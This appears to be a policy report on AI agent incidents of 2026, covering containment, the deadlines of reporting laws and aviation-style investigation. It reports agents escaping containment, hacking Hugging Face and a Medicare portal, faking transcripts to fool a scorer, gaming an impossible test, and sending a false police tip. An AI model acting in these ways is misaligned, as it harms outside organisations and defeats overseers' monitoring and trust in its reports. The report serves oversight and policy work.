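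These controls can't be used when the task itself needs the internet, as in AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5. An operator can monitor such a test closely but cannot disconnect the model without changing what the test measures. The same problem arises every day with customers' agents, which have to send emails and use websites.

Small security mistakes are also riskier with agents than with most attackers. A company may leave a misconfigured server in place for years without anyone finding it, but an operator whose agents are as persistent as OpenAI's, and share what they discover, should expect them to find it within days.

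Monitoring them is harder too. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests, because people cannot read all the data. Experts CyberScoop interviewed prefer combining human oversight, technical controls and AI.

The experts are right about the order of work. Most of the documented damage came through gaps that security teams already know how to close without any advance in AI research. Closing them addresses how a developer's agents got out, but the developer still has a model that tried to get out.

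### When the weights are public

None of the containment measures works fully on a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone who downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine, so the developer has no account to suspend or server to switch off. The developer can delete the original download page and change the licence, but existing copies remain. People can also retrain a copy to weaken its safeguards, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Stolen weights create the same problem, and the developer may not know who has them.

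Responsibility for containment then passes to whoever controls the next necessary step:

- Sites that distribute models can remove copies and warn people who downloaded them.
- Cloud companies can stop customers from running the model for attacks, if they can detect it.
- Businesses that built products on the model can replace it or restrict what it may do.
- The owners of likely targets can fix the weaknesses that the model is good at exploiting.
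- Police can pursue the person using it.

The developer still knows the model best, so it should publish a warning that defenders can act on, describe signs of the model's use where this would not help attackers, and offer a safer version. National cybersecurity agencies are well placed to coordinate the rest of the response, since they already distribute warnings about software flaws that the maker cannot fix on every machine.

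Public weights also help responders. Hugging Face analysed its breach with an open-weight model, which no outside company could have withdrawn halfway through the investigation. That benefit is a reason to judge each release by what the model can do. If a model could give substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon, the developer's last effective chance to contain it comes before publication.

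## Notifying authorities and affected parties

From January 2027, a developer whose agent causes a serious incident may have to notify five public bodies: one in California, one in New York, two in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. None of the laws that impose these duties requires the developer to tell the company or agency whose systems the agent entered. The deadlines start at different times, so a notice that is early under one law can be weeks late under another.

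| Rule | First notice due | Clock starts when the reporting company | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
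| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Has facts that support a reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | AI Office | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Becomes aware of its model's involvement | AI Office | Voluntary, for signatories |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2, 10 or 15 days | Becomes aware of the incident | National market surveillance authority | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
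| US cyber reporting law (CIRCIA) | 72 hours | Reasonably believes an incident occurred | CISA | Needs a final rule |
| White House task force | "Immediately" | Not specified | Federal officials | A demand without a statute behind it |

### The state laws

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

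The ordinary report is short. Each state's form must include fields for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but none of the laws requires them to, so errors in the first report can go uncorrected.

New York requires every frontier developer to report incidents. Under the New York State Senate's text, however, only large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, can be fined for failing to report.

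California already accepts confidential reports from developers and members of the public through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public will see only anonymised totals. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

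The California, New York and Illinois laws each offer a way to avoid duplicate reports. If a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, the state can let developers follow those instead. New York would still receive a copy of each federal report, but the text of California's SB 53 that AGORA reproduces has no such clause. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the federal rule must also require independent audits comparable to the state's own. A federal process that covered only incident notices could replace the reports to California and New York, but not those to Illinois.

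### The European rules

Article 55 of the AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities. The Act sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply, does:

- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
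- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

A developer has longer to report a death than a power cut, probably because a failing power grid needs an immediate response from several authorities, while establishing whether a model contributed to a death can take time. After the first report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has only the Act's vaguer standard to follow.

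Unlike the Act, the Code also addresses near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories have to consider near misses when they reassess their safety frameworks and update their model reports. Developers therefore have to track near misses, but the duty to notify still covers only serious incidents.

Article 73 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or software in medical devices. The provider must notify the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement of fundamental rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else. For a hiring tool, the duty usually falls on the company that built the tool, which may not be the company that trained the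 model inside it. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the guidance and reporting template that the Commission drafted in September 2025. Companies will have longer to prepare than they expected because an amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

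### The federal position in the US

None of the steps Washington took in the autumn of 2026 created a legal duty to report. At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure. According to Hoefer, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to work out how developers should alert federal officials, and did so at its first formal meeting. The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA then gave companies channels for voluntarily reporting control incidents and near misses.

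At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out. The word "immediately" is also hard to apply until the new process defines what counts as an incident, which official receives the notice, and whether the time to report runs from a suspicion or a finding. A company could send a vague report, or send it to the wrong office, and still claim to have complied.

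Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and disclosed this only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) dates Google's statement to 18 September.

The obvious federal model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Under it, companies in critical sectors must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They must also send updates when they learn something substantially new, whereas the state AI laws make such updates optional. These duties begin only once a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in 2025 it moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

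CIRCIA would still leave a gap if an agent attacked someone other than its developer, because it requires the victim to report. If Hugging Face had been a covered company, its 72 hours to report would have started by 13 July, when it cut off the intruder, and ended by 16 July. It could have met that deadline, since it had told law enforcement and the public by then, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The developer has that information, so an AI reporting law needs to require the developer to report as well.

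### When the clock starts

A deadline can run from when an incident happens, when the developer detects it, or when the developer confirms what it was. The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how far apart these can be. According to Hoefer, Anthropic's model sent the tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. The police objected to a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it, but Anthropic was unaware of the incident for nearly all of that time.

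In the Medicare portal case, Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the access to tell the Australian government. The notice is dated 10 September, so OpenAI must have discovered the access around 10 August. If the access happened on 18 June, the 84-day delay came from both slow detection (about 53 days) and slow notice (about 31 days).

The table applies the deadlines to three cases, assuming that each case qualified under every law and that the laws of 2027 were already in force. The deadlines run from the day of detection. For Hugging Face, that is 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to the breach. For Philadelphia, the table uses 25 September for "late September".

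| Case | Detected | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | EU Code | 15 days (California, Article 73) | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 25 July (5 days) | 4 August | 20 July |
| Medicare portal | About 10 August | 13 August | 15 August (5 days) | 25 August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia tip | About 25 September | 28 September | 10 October (15 days) | 10 October | Early October |

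The last column gives the dates of notices to the affected party. These laws don't require such notices, so the dates show only how fast the developer was able to act. OpenAI acted fast enough to meet every regime's deadline in the Hugging Face case. In the Medicare case, it would have missed the most generous deadline by 16 days and the strictest by 28. Anthropic's notice to the police would have met California's deadline but probably missed New York's.

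Whether a notice is on time depends on when the 72 hours start. If they had started when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, they would have ended on 21 June, about seven weeks before the company knew about the incident, so the deadline would have been impossible to meet. If they had started when OpenAI finished its investigation, the notice of 10 September might have been on time. OpenAI's apology shows why that would be a bad rule, since the company admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for the investigation to end.

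Detection is the best of the three, but the laws define it loosely. California's reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event or discovering that it meets the legal definition. For the Hugging Face breach, the second reading might have started the period on 26 August, when outside researchers reported that agents had falsified transcripts. The report would then have been due on 10 September instead of 4 August. New York's law is similarly unclear because it gives two starting points joined by "or" without saying that the earlier one applies. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

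It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the company's. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw that agents were using a package server as a message board. If the staff's knowledge counted and the event qualified, the 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, eleven days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Counting only what senior leaders knew would give a company a reason to keep bad news from them.

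Another problem with counting a reporting deadline from detection is that a developer can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. A credible warning from an outsider should therefore start the countdown, even if the developer hasn't yet confirmed it. Every notice should also give separate dates for when the incident happened, when anyone at the company first saw signs of it and when the company understood them. A regulator could then see that the Philadelphia case was mainly a failure to detect, which a tighter reporting deadline would not have fixed.

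### The EU inquiry and the dispute over what was owed

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But it prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". That month, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about separate cases of unauthorised cyber activity.

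On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the EU AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, so the inquiry goes well beyond whether OpenAI filed its notice properly.

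The EU has not yet opened a formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that proceedings could open that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that the decision may slip into January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

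*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One doubt is whether a break-in that hurt nobody meets the Act's definition of a serious incident. The other is whether the Act's duties apply before a model is released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that the duties in Article 55 apply only once a model is on the market, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never released.

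That second argument is weaker for this breach because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If the argument is right in general, Article 55 has a serious gap. A developer would not have to report an incident caused solely by an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, a setup used in some of the riskiest work of 2026. The Commission could try to close the gap by interpreting the article to cover such incidents, but a fine based on a disputed reading would probably be challenged in court. An amendment that explicitly covered training and internal testing would be safer.

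OpenAI has filed at least one report that the Act may not have required. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. Hennis finds it hard to fit the case into the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the wiki was dormant. The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

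Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which lowers the risk to a developer of filing in a doubtful case. Not filing could have much worse consequences if the Commission later decided that a report was due. However, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that a provider had to be precise about the measures it intended to take.

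### What the receiving office does with a notice

A notice achieves little while it waits to be reviewed. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, treats the triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also concludes that the state will have to ensure government receives enough information about serious incidents. These aims are in tension because a wider duty to report gives the same staff more notices to sort.

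The state laws already contain a crude triage rule, under which officials must review every report from a frontier developer but can choose whether to review reports from members of the public. Hugging Face would probably have counted as a member of the public in July, so the state could have left its report unread, even though no other report would have been available for a week. The German wiki raises the same problem, because outside researchers discovered what the agents were doing there, according to The Next Web. A better rule would require officials to read any report from a victim or researcher that includes logs or other checkable evidence.

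The recipient of a notice should first establish whether the activity is continuing and whether anyone else needs a warning. A notice that an agent is still inside a hospital's network should go to a person within minutes, even if the sender can't explain how the agent got in. The recipient should then check whether other developers could have the same weakness. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server that other companies also use, so a warning about it could have been useful long before anyone knew why the agents escaped. A notice that needs neither an urgent response nor a warning can wait for a periodic review.

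The states' four fields aren't enough to sort notices this way, because they don't cover whether the incident is over or who was affected. A developer could add both to the form in a few minutes.

### What affected parties need

The organisation affected by an incident needs information most urgently, because it may have to replace stolen passwords, find altered files and warn its own customers. An attacker may use a stolen password within the hour, whereas a regulator can still investigate if it is notified a week late.

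The state laws let officials share a report with other parts of government but don't mention sharing it with the victim, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Data protection laws often require notice to people whose personal data has leaked, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data. They also doubt that victims could rely on the main US anti-hacking statute, which requires proof of intentional access. An organisation may therefore have no right to be told about an intrusion and no easy way to recover its costs.

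Parnes's complaint that the October guidance neglects victims applies more strongly to these laws. The guidance at least recommends that developers coordinate with affected parties, while the laws could have required developers to notify them but did not.

How a developer gives notice matters as well as when. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal by emailing a general public inbox, so the message probably took a while to reach a security team. New York will require each large developer to register three contacts whom officials can reach with questions. Developers should also keep an up-to-date list of emergency contacts at national cybersecurity agencies, which can usually find the right person in their own government.

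A useful first notice to an affected party would contain:

- the times of the activity, with the time zone;
- the internet addresses, accounts and credentials that the agent used;
- what the agent read, changed, copied or left behind, as far as the developer knows;
- whether the activity has stopped, and how the developer knows that;
- the name and telephone number of an engineer who can answer questions.

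A developer can notify affected parties first and give its theory of why the agent acted as it did later. In July, Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had, and it made no practical difference whether the agents were looking for the test's answers or trying to fool the scorer.

The reasons for delaying a notice in some cases do not justify silence in the typical case of 2026. If criminals are involved, the police may want time before anyone alerts them, but an agent that acted without an attacker leaves no suspect to alert. A leaked notice could help other attackers if it described an unrepaired flaw, but the developer can warn a victim about stolen credentials without describing the flaw that exposed them. An early notice may also turn out to be wrong, and the recipient will have checked unaffected systems for nothing. However, a company can decide for itself how much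 checking a tentative warning deserves only if it receives the warning.

### Early and incomplete, or later and reliable

The state laws require a developer to report the date of an incident, a description and the reasons it qualifies, but not its cause. A developer can usually supply the date and description within 72 hours. The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines force companies to report causes before they know them. That concern is reasonable where a cause must be reported, since OpenAI's first public explanation of its agents' motive was wrong and the correction took five weeks.

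The third item is harder, because a developer often can't tell whether an event meets the fourth part of California's definition without investigating. A careful investigation will be slow, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can use that as an excuse to delay further. The first notice should therefore state only which part of the definition might apply, and leave the question of whether it does for later.

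The drawbacks of reporting early are good reasons to limit what the first notice contains, but they don't justify delaying it. A later report is more likely to be accurate, takes less of the responders' time in the worst hours, and spares officials from acting on guesses. A mistake in an early report can also do lasting damage, for instance by naming the wrong company as the source. But although the month OpenAI spent completing its Medicare investigation may have improved its account, Services Australia didn't know during that month that it had an intrusion to investigate.

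A shared framework could separate the stages like this, borrowing the later intervals from the EU Code:

| Deadline | Recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the developer has reason to believe that its agent entered or altered someone's system | The affected party | Technical facts needed for self-defence, with doubts marked |
| 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | One authority, which forwards it to the others | What happened, when, who was affected, whether it has stopped, what is unknown |
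| Every four weeks until resolved | Both | Corrections and newly found victims |
| 60 days after resolution | Both, with sensitive details removed where necessary | Causes and repairs |

On this schedule, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare access around 11 August instead of 10 September. Hugging Face would have heard by 21 July, one day later than it did. The Philadelphia police would have heard about a week earlier at most, because Anthropic took so long to notice the tip.

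The single authority is the hardest part to arrange. California, New York and Illinois could accept one shared form without changing their laws much, since they already require the same four items. The EU is unlikely to let an American agency receive notices on its behalf, and a country such as Australia will want to hear directly about an intrusion into its own systems. Developers will probably have to send several copies of the same notice for some time. This burden is tolerable if the copies are identical, but much less so if developers have to deal with each authority's own definitions, deadlines and questions while still trying to stop an agent.

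## Investigating causes

The first notice of an incident can leave out the cause because nobody knows it yet. In most of the AI incidents of 2026, the developer has chosen who investigates the cause and what they may see. In aviation, an international treaty settles both questions before any crash.

### How aviation investigates

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, governs air accident investigations. Broadly, an accident is an event in the operation of an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains major damage or goes missing. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate that "an accident nearly occurred". *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13*, a page from Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI), says the difference between the two "lies only in the result". Investigators can therefore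 learn as much from a near collision as from a crash.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that publishes the Annex, says the sole objective of these investigations is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion fault or liability (ICAO, 2018). Courts and prosecutors can pursue fault separately. This separation lets investigators ask what would have prevented a crash even if nobody broke a rule.

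IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, sets out the procedure:

1. The state where the accident happened notifies the states that registered, operate, designed and manufactured the aircraft.
2. It opens an investigation, names an investigator-in-charge and protects the wreckage. The investigating authority must be independent of aviation regulators and of anyone else who could interfere.
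3. Each of the other states may send an accredited representative, with technical advisers.
4. If the accident attracts heightened public attention, the authority should publish a preliminary report of established facts within 30 days.
5. The participating states get 30 days to comment on the draft final report, or 60 if they ask. The authority appends any comments it rejects.
6. The final report should be public within 12 months if possible. If it is late, the authority publishes a progress statement on each anniversary.

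The final report separates facts, analysis, conclusions and recommendations, and its conclusions cover systemic causes as well as immediate ones.

Congress charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) with investigating every civil aviation accident in the US and significant events in other forms of transport, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to carry them out. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, but it may refuse to carry it out.

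The midair collision of an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how much depends on that answer. The board adopted its conclusions on 27 January 2026, and NTSB (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The probable cause combined a helicopter route too close to a runway, an overloaded control tower and Army pilots who did not know about errors in their instruments. The Federal Aviation Administration's failure to implement earlier recommendations on collision avoidance was a contributing factor, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

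The board then pressed Congress in public. In February 2026, two of its members wrote to a House committee that they could not support its aviation safety bill because it did not fully respond to the recommendations (Homendy and Graham, 2026). The committee accepted the board's technical help, and a revised text in March would require the agencies to act. Public pressure worked here, but only after an ignored warning had contributed to a fatal crash.

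### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Cybersecurity's nearest equivalent, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, lasted about three years in its original form. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 with members from government and industry. It reviewed the Log4Shell flaw in widely used logging software, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 compromises of Microsoft Exchange mailboxes, as Gizmodo recounts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised the company's security culture. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on cooperation.

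In January 2025 the department's acting secretary ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, citing the "misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board had recently begun investigating how Salt Typhoon, a group that the US links to China, had hacked nine American telecommunications firms. One dismissed member said it had taken a few years to settle how the board investigates, and a former member expected any successors to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). A memo could interrupt the work because the board depended on executive action for its existence, whereas abolishing the NTSB would take an act of Congress.

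### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

The first substantial AI counterpart is the review by the three researchers from METR and Redwood Research. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, worked at its offices for six days across three visits, and interviewed nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis.

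OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. By the second visit, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the agents' relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI supplied more for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether this larger set was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and had AI tools look for the author of each. The tools traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely agent.

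The team learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. If the investigation had ended when first planned, the public would not have seen the best evidence of deception, which bears directly on whether the breach met California's legal definition.

OpenAI also had considerable control over the questions and the report. It and the team agreed on seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The team's private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. The team could state publicly whether the cuts mattered, and it reported that they did not affect its conclusions except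 where noted.

These terms are very different from aviation's. Under Annex 13, as *Introduction to Accident Investigation* quotes it, the body running an investigation has "unrestricted authority over its conduct". An aircraft's manufacturer can have its objections included in an appendix, whereas Wijk and colleagues edited their report's emphasis and tone, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments. They also acknowledge that, while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for being open about this pressure, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not face it.

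### What the investigation found, and what it could not answer

The team found several contributing causes. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets cannot be broken into by the assigned route. Agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package server. The server did not keep its users apart, so the agents found one another there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, so they had time to organise.

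The last cause was a misunderstanding. The agents had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents had already found a shortcut that would have earned full marks, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the supposed scorer.

This explains the pressure on the agents better than it explains their response. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and most of those on the board joined in anyway. One OpenAI researcher noted that they had learned in training to collaborate in some settings, which might be part of the reason. But the terms excluded questions about training, as well as whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

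| Level of cause | Question | Who examined it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | How could agents get out and communicate? | OpenAI, and in part the outside team |
| Task | What pushed them to cheat? | The outside team |
| Training | Why were they willing to attack a real company? | No outsider |
| Organisation | Why did the warnings of May and June not stop the tests? | No outsider |

OpenAI's containment also prevented an important experiment. The company had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the team could not rerun it to see which conditions produced the behaviour. It would be better to keep one isolated copy for investigators, much as an aviation authority keeps the wreckage after a crash.

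The analysis was another weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The team noticed no deliberate lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any. Using another developer's model as a second analyst would have been a sensible check.

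The report appeared 28 days after the agreement and 44 days after the attack ended. It resembles a preliminary report in aviation, with established facts and some early analysis. Nobody has yet written the equivalent of a final report.

The outside team had agreed not to examine decision-making and safety culture, and OpenAI's own account does not fill that gap. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company engaged CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings. But thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains of a lack of self-reflection on both subjects.

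Senators have since tried to get answers by letter. Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list every case in which its agents had escaped containment and to say whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (midian182) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent the chief executive 16 questions. Such inquiries can establish who is responsible, but a senator's office is poorly equipped to analyse 1,300 transcripts.

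### Finding the root cause in a model

Anthropic went further into its models' behaviour when it investigated its own incidents. It combined four methods, all of them imperfect.

| Method | What investigators do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | Compare what the model wrote with what it did | Models do not write down everything that influences them |
| Follow-up questions | Pause the transcript and question the model | Answers change with the wording |
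| Interpretability tools | Translate the model's internal activity into words | The tools can invent explanations |
| Edited reruns | Change the evidence and see whether the action changes | The simulated surroundings are not exact |

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that diagnosis, which had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

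In edited reruns of Claude Mythos 5, investigators added evidence at one decision point that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns, much the same as without the added evidence, so its stated belief had little influence on its conduct. However, an unambiguous message that it had reached a live system made it abandon the original plan.

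A reminder of the task's scope had a strong but short-lived effect. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action because it has already begun.

Anthropic could not trace the behaviour to a definitive root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Adding more alignment training reduced it. This helps fix the current model but does not show what caused the problem, and the next model may develop it again.

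METR would look for causes in training more directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises METR's July proposal, under which outside researchers could run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation, which means retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

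Experiments of this kind find large causes much more easily than small ones. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the rates of misbehaviour with and without a suspected cause. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, investigators need roughly this many independent runs of each version:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The smaller a cause's effect, the more runs investigators need to detect it. If removing the cause cuts misbehaviour from 60% to 10%, about a dozen runs are enough, but a cut from 50% to 45% requires about 1,560. Investigators can rerun part of a transcript that many times, but they may not be able to retrain a frontier model even a few times. An investigation may therefore never separate several small causes in the training data.

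### How far the comparison with aviation holds

An aircraft's recorders survive most crashes, and the aircraft cannot edit them. AI transcripts are richer in one respect, since they often include the model's reasoning before each action, but OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their transcripts. Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can rerun an incident, although the value of a rerun depends on how accurately they reconstruct what the agent saw.

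AI models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner type flies for decades, so a report that takes a year can still protect most of the fleet, but a frontier model may be obsolete by the time such a report is finished. Anthropic has examined its January incident less closely than the others, partly because it involved an early version of an older model with different training. Recommendations about training practices, test design and staff decisions will usually stay useful longer than recommendations about one model.

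The hardest difference between aviation and AI investigations to overcome is in how investigators establish causes. Aviation investigators can test a broken part against known physics and decades of similar failures. Anthropic's investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than the newer methods, even though relying too heavily on the model's own statements had led to the mistaken July diagnosis. An AI incident report should therefore state how confident investigators are in each cause and which method supports it, instead of naming a single probable cause.

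The case for aviation's institutions still holds, because their rules on custody of evidence, participation, deadlines and independence don't depend on understanding the inside of a model. Those rules would have been most useful for the questions about OpenAI's organisation, which ordinary interviews and internal messages could answer.

### Proposals for mandatory investigation

GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. To support these investigations, it proposes specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents. In 2024, CSET had already called for an independent AI incident investigation agency.

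Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes their complaint that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. They would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it, protect certain confidential information by statute and give one agency priority to avoid duplication.

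"Sufficiently serious" needs a precise definition, since developers already have tens of thousands of questionable episodes to review. A workable rule would be to investigate whenever an agent enters an outsider's system without authorisation, or when only luck prevents it from doing so. About ten known cases from 2026 involved such an entry, few enough for a small agency to handle. The agency could also choose to investigate an internal case with unusually high potential harm.

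Annex 13 suggests how countries could share the work. In the Medicare portal breach, Australia would have led the investigation because the incident happened there, and the US would have taken part as the developer's home country, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. When an outside lab runs another company's model, as in Google's case, both the lab and the developer would take part.

GovAI also proposes requiring developers to plan how they will fix failures, with follow-up to ensure that they carry out those plans. This would go further than the NTSB's powers, and OpenAI's failed repair of its package server in July supports this requirement. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that a repair works before it treats a recommendation as complete. The investigator should be separate from the regulator, because the regulator's inaction may be one of the causes, as it was in the Washington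 collision.

### Who should investigate

| | Company-led | Hired or invited outsiders | Statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the law lets it compel |
| Speed | Starts at once | Days or weeks, after agreeing terms | Slow to establish; full reports may take a year |
| Independence | None | Partial, since the company can end the relationship | Strongest, if its funding and members are secure |
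| Secrecy | Company decides what to publish | Company usually controls redactions | Law decides what stays confidential |

Company-led investigations are better than their lack of independence suggests. Anthropic withdrew a diagnosis that blamed the test set-up more than the model, even though it was the more flattering explanation. But the prospect of outside scrutiny helped, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

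METR's agreement with Anthropic is also broader than the one with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. An investigation this deep takes time, and in late November METR still had not listed a report from it in *Updates*, its list of publications.

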